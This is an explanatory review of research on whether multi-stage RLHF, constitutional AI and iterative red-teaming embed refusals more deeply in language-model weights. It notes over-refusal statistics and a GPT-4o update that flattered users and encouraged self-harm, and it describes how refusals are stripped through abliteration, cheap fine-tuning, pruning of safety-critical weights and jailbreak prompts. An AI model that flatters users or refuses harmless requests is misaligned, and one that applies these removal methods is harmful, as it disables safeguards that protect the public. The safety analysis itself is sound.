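# Do multi-stage RLHF, constitutional AI and iterative red-teaming embed refusals deeper in model weights?

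## Refusals, model weights and the claim that training can embed them deeper

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Before releasing one to the public, developers usually train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. That training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the program computes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change them again, and small changes often remove most of the refusals without breaking the rest of the model.

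Some researchers suspect that multi-stage RLHF, constitutional AI and iterative red-teaming each embed refusals deeper in a model's weights, which makes them harder to remove by editing the model. Whether this is right depends partly on what "deeper" means and partly on how one determines that a refusal is gone.

### From a request to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the list, computes a change and adds the change back in. One part of the layer, attention, draws in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, reworks each token's list on its own. For a single token,

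$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \Delta_l$$

where $h_l$ is the list that enters layer $l$ and $\Delta_l$ is what the layer adds. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer activations, and the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are new every time.

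*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the framework many researchers now use to describe how layers pass information to each other. *Talking Heads* found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, each made up of a few directions, and that later layers read them from there. If a refusal signal travels along only a few directions, a small edit might block it. Researchers have found a refusal direction in many models, which separates, on average, the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

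Refusals come from the model's weights, not from a separate module. When the model processes a harmful request, its activations make an opening like "I can't help with that" more probable than one that complies. Hosted chat services often add filters outside the model that block requests or answers, and to a user the result can look much the same. These filters do not protect a downloaded model, which carries only the refusals in its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs such a model can simply switch the filters off.

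Developers usually do safety training late, after pretraining the model on trillions of tokens of text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that later training has difficulty removing it. So a model that refuses to explain something can often still explain it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave 420 harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, to the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. It gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of them, compared with 1.2% after one form of preference training. The same training also increased over-refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused, from 6.0% to 34.4%.

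### A misleading prompt, further training, a direct edit

Refusals can fail without any change to the weights. A user can wrap a harmful request in a role-play, a code or a long argument so that the resulting activations no longer lead to a refusal. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, are also vulnerable, but the developer can watch for attacks and patch the model.

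Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects studies in which a handful of harmful examples, or even ordinary harmless data, weakened refusals. In one study, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Refusals in some closed models can be weakened this way too, because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

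A weight edit changes a model's parameters directly, without further training. People often call it abliteration when the aim is to remove refusals. It requires access to the weights, so it is a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The edit lasts across requests, unlike a prompt attack, which has to succeed each time, and whoever made the edited model can share it.

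The developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a downloadable file (Hadley, 2026). Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

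How much this matters depends on what downloadable models can do, and they are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had stronger private models earlier. A general index also does not measure any particular dangerous skill. Still, a developer who relies on refusals to keep a new ability from people who would misuse it can expect a downloadable model with similar general ability within months.

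### The argument for deeper refusals

Multi-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to imitate written example answers. They then run one or more rounds of training towards answers preferred by people, or by a reward model fitted to people's choices. In constitutional AI, the model criticises, revises and ranks answers according to written principles, so AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback. In iterative red-teaming, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, developers train the model on what the testers find, and the process repeats.

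Young (2025) makes the claim about depth explicitly in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*. Young edited eight models to remove refusals and found that the one with the fewest left had been aligned using only direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Young took this to suggest that "multi-stage alignment creates more distributed safety representations". Young inferred this from the models' behaviour after editing, without measuring how any of them stored refusal, and wanted more DPO-only models before concluding anything stronger.

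Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. These training methods change where or how a network stores refusal.
2. They spread refusal more widely through the network, or tie it to abilities that an attacker wants to keep.
3. A weight edit has more trouble removing refusal that a network stores in this way.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that training can change how a network stores refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained three pretrained models with SFT, with SFT on examples that spell out reasons for the safety decision, and with a preference method called ORPO. Within each model, the three resulting refusal directions differed from the pretrained model's and from one another. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasons. This suggests that the training objective affects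 how the network represents refusal, in a somewhat consistent way. But the experiment does not cover full RLHF, because the researchers excluded methods that generate new answers and rewards during training, which would have complicated the comparison.

The next premise combines two ideas, that refusal is more spread out and that it is tied to other abilities. These need different evidence because a model could have one property without the other. If refusal is more spread out, an edit has to reach more places, or more directions, to remove it. If refusal is tied to other abilities, an edit might remove it quite easily but leave the attacker with a worse model. Either property would help a defender.

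The last premise does not follow from the others. Refusal might involve many components and still pass through one narrow point on its way to the output, in which case a narrow edit at that point would be enough to remove it. Young (2026) reviews work on models with several refusal directions in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and similarly observes that the existence of many directions does not establish that an attacker has to remove many.

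A high count of refusals that survive an edit is also weak evidence that training embedded them deeply, unless someone has examined the model's internals. Young (2026) lists three reasons unrelated to safety training why a model may keep refusing. Some architectures rescale each layer's output in a way that blunts certain edits, and later layers can sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones. The prompts that researchers use to estimate the refusal direction can also contaminate the estimate, so that the edit misses part of its target.

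There is some evidence that training can make refusals more durable. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that models whose safety training consisted only of refusals were the most fragile under weight edits, while a combination of filtered, rephrased and labelled pretraining data gave partial protection. This is weak evidence that multi-stage RLHF, constitutional AI or iterative red-teaming would do the same, because the protection came from pretraining and all three are normally applied afterwards.

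### Measuring what an edit removes

In the basic experiment, researchers give the original model a set of harmful requests and count its refusals, then edit the model and count again. The share of requests that the edited model still refuses is its residual refusal.

The number of refusals before the edit matters as much as the number after it. Young (2026) compared two releases of Mistral Small and found that, before editing, the older one refused 55.7% of the harmful requests and the newer one 73.6%. A gap that large could persist after editing and be mistaken for resistance to the edit.

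Chance also affects measured residual refusal. A rate of 25% on 100 requests has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 34%. The editing process adds further randomness. When Young repeated ten edits with a different random seed, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. A ten-point difference between two models, each edited once, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them. Residual refusal is also measured after a single attempt at removal, and a more persistent attacker may reduce it further.

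To see whether refusal is tied to other abilities, researchers test a model's knowledge, reasoning or programming before and after editing it to remove refusals. How much ability the model loses depends on the edit as well as the model. In Young's 2025 comparison, one edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score on school mathematics problems from 70.9% to 52.1%, while another left it at 72.4%. The large drop could mean that refusal and mathematics rely on some of the same mechanisms in that model. The second edit would be evidence against this if it removed as many refusals, but Young counted the remaining refusals only for the first.

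A cheaper check is KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original's. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $P(i)$ and the edited model gives it $Q(i)$, then

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose only two opening words are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. An edited model that makes identical predictions has a divergence of zero. One that gives the words 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.04 (with natural logarithms), and one that gives them 50% each has a divergence of about 0.37. Young (2025) averaged the divergence over harmless requests and treated values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift.

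Both of Young's studies computed divergence for only the first token of the answer, but a model can begin an answer normally and then go wrong. Across 56 modified models in the 2026 study, first-token divergence had essentially no correlation with loss of ability (−0.03), whereas divergence over whole answers did (−0.48, with more divergence going with lower scores). One edited model lost an average of 21.4 points across five tests even though its first-token divergence stayed within the study's limit.

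### What counts as a refusal

All of this depends on telling refusals from answers. The quick way is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked this method against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Keyword matching was right on 77.5% and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. The language model GPT-4o, used as a judge, was right on 94.0%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for its own AI judge on 100 responses.

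Keyword searches also err in the other direction, counting a response as a refusal when the model warns that something is illegal and then explains it anyway. Edited models seem to do this often. In Young (2025), keywords classified 72.2% of 900 responses from edited models as non-refusals, while a trained classifier put the share at 95.7%. In the 2026 study, keyword searches over the full text of edited models' answers gave refusal rates 8.4 points higher than an AI judge called WildGuard. When only the first 100 tokens were searched, the two methods agreed on average but differed by about 7 points in either direction for individual models. Their agreement on individual answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.40 for the edited ones. Keyword searches can therefore overstate how many refusals survive an edit, because they count leftover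 disclaimers as refusals.

AI judges are better than phrase matching at identifying refusals, though people do not always agree on what counts as one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, against 90.0% for phrase matching. Those figures cover only responses on which the human annotators agreed, and pairs of annotators agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3%. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a pair of AI judges made eight errors, seven of which were labelling a response a refusal or partial refusal when the human reader saw compliance. Some of the disagreement depends on how refusal is defined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable details, and another team could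 reasonably count it differently. The question of whether training embeds refusals deeper depends on results from edited models, but nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on such models, as Young (2026) acknowledges.

A model that does not refuse may still give a useless answer. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) altered a model's internal features so strongly that it produced nonsense, and found that phrase matching and one AI judge both scored the nonsense as successful harmful answers. Such breakdowns were rare in Young's 2026 study, but a second classifier labeled only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals in the main comparison as harmful.

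## Where refusal is found inside trained models

To study what form refusal takes inside a network, some researchers change a model's activations while it reads a request and check whether its answer changes. Others delete some of the model's weights or copy weights from one model into another. Researchers can learn little about this form from counting refusals before and after an edit.

### The refusal direction

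One can treat a token's activations at a given layer as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where requests that have something in common often land near each other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the points for harmful requests, averaged the points for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

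The difference $r$ is the refusal direction. If each activation had only two numbers, averages of (5, 1) and (1, 1) would give a difference of (4, 0), so the two kinds of request would differ only along the first axis.

This is only a correlation. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and the difference might not affect the model's output. So Arditi and colleagues ran two causal tests. First, they removed the component of the activations along the direction while the model processed 100 harmful requests. Models that normally refused nearly all such requests largely stopped refusing. They then added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

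Both tests worked in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The developers of the Llama and Gemma models used preference training for safety, while those of the Qwen and Yi models relied on fine-tuning. So preference training does not by itself stop refusal from depending on one direction. It could still weaken that dependence, but these tests did not measure whether it does.

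Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. They computed many candidate directions in each model and kept the one with the strongest effect and the fewest side effects. They also do not know what the direction represents, and it might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Being able to control refusal at some point in a network also does not show that the network computes refusal there. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models that accept sound as input. Removing one direction made these models less likely to open with a refusal, but the opening did not determine the rest of the answer. The share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 75% in one model to zero in another.

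### More directions, and what they add

Averaging gives one direction per location. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched by optimisation for any direction that would pass both causal tests while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from several directions at right angles to each other, $b_1, \dots, b_n$, and contains every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts:

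$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Every direction in an ideal cone controls refusal, but the cones with the most dimensions fell far short of this, since more directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. In the Qwen family, this decline was slower in larger models. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream leaves more room for separate directions. The 14-billion-parameter model's stream has 5,120 numbers per token, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

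A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean that a model has five separate refusal mechanisms. Directions at right angles do not interfere at the layer where one is removed, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers, and removing the second weakened the first.

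They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer. Several refusal directions met it, though the effect weakened as the search went on. In the smallest Gemma model, removing several of these at once suppressed more refusals than removing one, and removing enough of them suppressed more than removing the ordinary refusal direction. This is reasonable evidence for more than one mechanism. Prompts can also affect these directions, and a string of text optimised to suppress one of them got past the model's refusals 36% of the time.

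The result is harder to interpret because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which they had produced using the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The additional directions also seem to matter much less than the main one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranked several directions in Qwen 3 8B by importance. Removing the others but not the first was much less effective. Adding the second made the model refuse some harmless requests but soon made it produce nonsense, and adding the third or fourth did almost nothing. The paper leaves open whether this reflects the model or an implementation mistake.

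*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control it reliably. For refusals that come from safety training, that number was one, even though several distinct directions gave comparable control.

These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, because a model can have several refusal directions while an attacker often needs only one of them to turn off refusal. Both findings are now fairly well established. For safety refusals, they support Young's warning about counting directions. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so a very large model could be different.

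### Refusals that have nothing to do with safety

Models also decline requests because some information is missing, because they lack an ability, or because the question assumes they have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including over-refusal, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. It computed a direction for each kind and measured how closely the directions agreed, using cosine similarity:

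$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A value of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Directions for refusing unsafe or inappropriate content were more similar to each other than to directions for refusing requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

Yet these directions had almost the same effect when the researchers steered the model, which means adding a direction to its activations as it writes. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of those it should answer. Directions can't differ much in effect when the model refuses nearly everything. But weaker steering produced broadly the same trade-off between the two rates, with the non-safety directions taking effect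 a little more gradually. The directions differed more clearly in the wording of the refusals. The one for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced curt expressions of confusion.

Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal better than adding them did. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. Removing a single direction drawn from all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly, eliminating 70% to 87% of them on a mixed test set, depending on the model.

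The paper explains this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or two kinds and seemed to govern topic or style. If that is right, the directions differ because they mix the features differently, and they have similar effects because they all include the core.

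Over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests, may be spread across more directions in a model's activations than the refusal of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more components for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. Removing one direction might therefore suppress refusals of harmful requests more completely than over-refusals.

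### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

A model could fail to refuse because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to tell these apart by looking at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that the software adds after the request.

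Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the full prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request that it answered sat among the requests it accepted. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions represent different things.

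To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second half of that result is ambiguous because models also use "No" to refuse. When a reader of the forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked about this, the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly carries a signal to produce refusal words, which may not amount to truly declining to answer. So the test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it does not prove that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm intact.

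A partial replication gave less clear results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in a Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions. The geometric part of the finding seems better supported. *HARC* (2026) measured the angle between harmfulness and refusal directions in every layer and found that they diverge more in some layers than others, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The same general structure appeared in five model families.

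If refusing and recognizing harm are separate, a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still recognize them as harmful. This is roughly what happened when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, but their internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. Some misleading prompts also suppressed the refusal signal and left much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector the researchers built to read the harmfulness signal directly identified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. This suggests that models already have the knowledge a deeper kind of refusal would need.

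Refusal seems to use more of that knowledge in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgments, copied part of the activations containing moral content from one to the other, and measured how far the model's refusal signal and moral judgment moved. In OLMo-3 7B, copying more moral content moved the judgment further, up to 66% of the effect of a full copy, but the refusal signal levelled off at about 24%, close to what the harm direction alone produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal signal reached 85% and the judgment 79%, which suggests that refusal in that model draws on moral content more broadly.

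The same contrast appeared when Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal. OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgments barely changed (73% against 75%), while Llama's fell from 75% to about 60%. Removing random directions did not have that effect. Refusal in Llama was therefore tied to another ability, which is one of the two properties that the argument for deeper refusals requires. The example is rather modest, however, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack may not mind a model with worse moral judgment, and the experiment does not show a loss in programming or reasoning. The OLMo-3 comparison rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for the gap between refusal and judgment includes zero. The two models also differ in far more than their safety training, so the experiment cannot show that any particular method caused the difference.

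### Which weights carry refusal

A direction describes activations, and many weights can contribute to it. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to the parts of the network that write it. The most important attention head (one of many attention units in each layer) accounted for about 12% of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the network wrote at the point of decision.

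Even so, removing one direction took the model's refusals from 25% to zero. This is a weak test because the starting rate was low, but the result fits the possibility that many components produce refusal and all of them act through the same few dimensions. In all four models in the study, activations at the last position before the answer effectively varied along only 8 to 15 dimensions. Training that involved more attention heads in refusal would not necessarily increase that number.

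In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find the weights responsible for refusal. They searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights fitted that description. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from zero to over 90%, judged by whether its replies contained refusal phrases. The model kept most of its general ability, with average accuracy on six standard tests staying above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

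The 3% figure covers only weights that serve safety and little else, a much smaller group than all the weights that contribute to refusal. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for safety, whether or not the model also needed them for other things, average accuracy dropped to about 35%. Refusal in Llama 2 therefore shared weights with general abilities, but an attacker could avoid most of the damage by removing only weights that were not shared. The overlap was smaller in the MLPs than in attention.

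In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which weights can bring refusal into a model that lacks it. They used two pairs of open-weight models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. The models in each pair share an architecture, but only one has had the safety training under study. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner, then tested the hybrid on requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the partner had answered, so they could trace any refusals to the copied weights.

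In the largest test, on the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights transferred 61 of 100 refusals, compared with 8 for copying all the attention weights. The model with the copied MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, while the one with the copied attention weights refused 2.

In the Qwen models, transplanting the MLPs transferred 61 refusals and transplanting attention transferred 8. But the MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as attention, so the two transplants did about equally well per weight. The Llama pair is stronger evidence that refusal is mainly in the MLPs, because there they hold only about four times as many weights as attention and transferred 42 of 90 refusals, against 5 for attention.

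Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that added the most refusals. They ran this search on three sets of harmful requests for each pair. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but a tie-break based on other safe answers decided two of them. In one search on the Qwen pair, five blocks tied with 3 refusals out of 30, and in one on the Llama pair, no single block transferred any refusals.

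The 100-request test gives a better idea of how concentrated refusal is:

| MLP weights copied from the safety-trained Qwen model | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Best two blocks | 29 | 2 |
| Best four blocks | 52 | 14 |
| Best six blocks | 64 | 23 |
| All seven blocks | 61 | 33 |

Layers 8–11 were only slightly ahead of the next best block, layers 20–23, which transferred 11 refusals. The number of transferred refusals peaked with six of the seven blocks and fell when the last was added. Refusal therefore seems to be spread across most of the MLPs, with a mild concentration in the middle and some interaction between blocks. Single blocks transferred far fewer refusals in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues suggest that the amount and variety of safety training might explain the difference, but they did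 not test this.

Other studies also point to the middle of the network but disagree on exactly where. *Tripwire* (2026) counted the MLP units, or neurons, most closely associated with safety and found that they were most common in layers 12–16 of two Llama models and layers 15–21 of Qwen2.5 7B, and almost absent from the early layers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) re-implemented an earlier method for locating "safety layers" and found signs of them across several datasets. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement, since a layer can contain many safety-related neurons without being the most useful one to transplant.

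The roles of attention and MLPs are also less separate than the transplant figures imply. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues that MLP neurons transform and stabilise a safety signal already in the residual stream. Because an MLP processes each token separately, the paper argues, its neurons do not detect which token in a request is harmful. The MLP weights could then hold much of what safety training changed while still depending on attention to gather information across tokens.

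Wei and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 would keep refusing harmful requests if they froze the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary, harmless examples. After 50 examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests with nothing frozen, and 85% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing made much difference only when the fine-tuning used ten examples. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, knowing which weights produce refusal would not be enough to preserve it.

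## What it could mean for refusal to be deeper

"Deeper" can refer to at least five properties of a trained model, and a model can have some of them without the others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied one of these properties in detail and remarked that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional". The five are:

- Token depth: how far into an answer safety training has changed the model's word choices.
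- Position among the layers: where in the stack, from the first layer to the last, the network produces refusal.
- Number of directions: how many dimensions of activation space the refusal signals for different requests occupy.
- Spread over parameters: how many of the model's weights contribute to refusal.
- Entanglement: how much refusal shares with useful abilities, so that removing it damages the model.

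The argument that safety training makes refusals harder to edit out depends on how many directions or parameters refusal involves, or how entangled it is with the model's other abilities. But much of the research on "deep" alignment measures token depth, which is how far into a response the effects of alignment extend. Token depth could be unrelated to how hard refusals are to edit out.

### Directions and stable rank

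To get the refusal signal for one harmful request, researchers take its activations and subtract the average activations for harmless requests. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, stacks these signals as the rows of a matrix $M$ and computes its stable rank:

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The denominator, the squared spectral norm, is the most that any single direction contributes to that sum. If every signal lies along the same direction, the two are equal and the stable rank is 1. If the signals divide evenly among three perpendicular directions, the stable rank is 3.

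Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a model refused whenever its refusal signal had a length of at least 2. In model A, two harmful requests both produce the signal (3, 3). The squares of these four numbers add up to 36, all of it along the diagonal, so the stable rank is 1. The average of the two signals lies along the same diagonal, and removing that direction leaves (0, 0) for both requests, so the model answers them.

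In model B, one request produces the signal (4, 0) and the other produces (0, 4). The squares add up to 32 and no direction accounts for more than 16, so the stable rank is 2. The average signal is (2, 2), again on the diagonal. Removing the diagonal subtracts (2, 2) from each signal, leaving (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Both have a length of about 2.83, so model B still refuses both requests. Its signals were slightly weaker than model A's to begin with (4 against 4.24), so its resistance comes from their different directions rather than their strength.

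An attacker who removes both directions defeats model B too. Having more directions makes removal harder, but how much harder depends on what else the model uses them for. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, losing two might do no noticeable harm. Labunets notes that removing more directions is a practical attack only if the model still performs well afterward and the directions carry over to other prompts, but did not test such attacks.

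The example also assumes that the rest of the network responds to a refusal signal in any direction. If later layers responded only to the diagonal, the leftover (2, −2) would have no effect, because its two parts cancel along that line. Model B would then stop refusing after one removal, despite its stable rank of 2. Labunets warns that stable rank measures neither the strength of a refusal signal nor its causal role.

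Labunets studied one small model, OLMo-2 1B, and found that the stable rank of its refusal signals was only about 1 to 3 across seven sets of prompts. In a further experiment, sets with a higher stable rank lost slightly fewer refusals when Labunets removed one direction. Labunets traces part of this to how varied the opening words of the refusals are.

### Layers, weights and useful abilities

Position among the layers is perhaps the most literal meaning of "deep in the network", but it gives little protection by itself. Someone with a copy of the weights can change layer 3 as easily as layer 30. Position could still matter indirectly if many other abilities depend on the layers an attacker has to alter.

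Zong and colleagues suggest that the mild concentration they found in the middle of the network helps explain why refusals are so brittle, because a targeted change can have a large effect if refusals depend heavily on a small share of the parameters. They also point out that transplants show where a network stores safety-relevant information, but not how it computes a refusal.

Later layers of a network do not necessarily distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly than earlier layers do. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) plotted the activations for harmful requests and for harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The two groups were visibly separate at some intermediate layers and overlapped more in later ones.

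Layer position can also vary independently of the number of directions. In the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B, the refusal directions from layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect on refusals. Labunets notes that the refusal direction of a layer with a fairly high stable rank can barely affect behaviour, while a layer with a lower stable rank can affect it more.

Refusal can be spread over many parameters and still depend on one direction. Suppose 100 components of model A each add (0.03, 0.03) to the residual stream, producing the signal (3, 3). Deleting any ten of them leaves (2.7, 2.7), and the model still refuses. Blocking the diagonal cancels all 100 contributions at once, because refusal in this model still has a stable rank of 1. OLMo-3 7B looked somewhat like this in Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, with many attention heads contributing to refusals that depended on one direction.

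Conversely, a single component could write both of model B's signals, (4, 0) for one request and (0, 4) for the other. Deleting that component would then remove both signals, which removing the average direction could not do. So whether a spread-out refusal is hard to remove depends on whether the attacker deletes weights or blocks directions.

Entanglement, by contrast, means that removing refusal damages other abilities, without necessarily making removal harder. Suppose model A also uses the diagonal for arithmetic. Removing the diagonal would immediately end its refusals but leave it unable to add. Model B might instead have two refusal directions that nothing else uses. An attacker would have more to remove, but removing it would not harm the model's other abilities.

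How much entanglement helps a defender depends on which ability is damaged when refusals are removed. A model that lost its knowledge of chemistry would be much less useful to someone trying to make a weapon than one that lost some of its moral judgment, as Llama 3.1 8B did.

### A few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained versions. They chose these models because the developers had aligned them more rigorously than most other open models. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

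These stock phrases sharply reduce harmful answers even in pretrained models with no safety training. Such models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests, but when the researchers forced their answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretrained models have evidently learned from their training text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal opening very likely and changing little else.

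To see whether the chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each request and fed it to both versions of each model. At every position $k$ in the answer they computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

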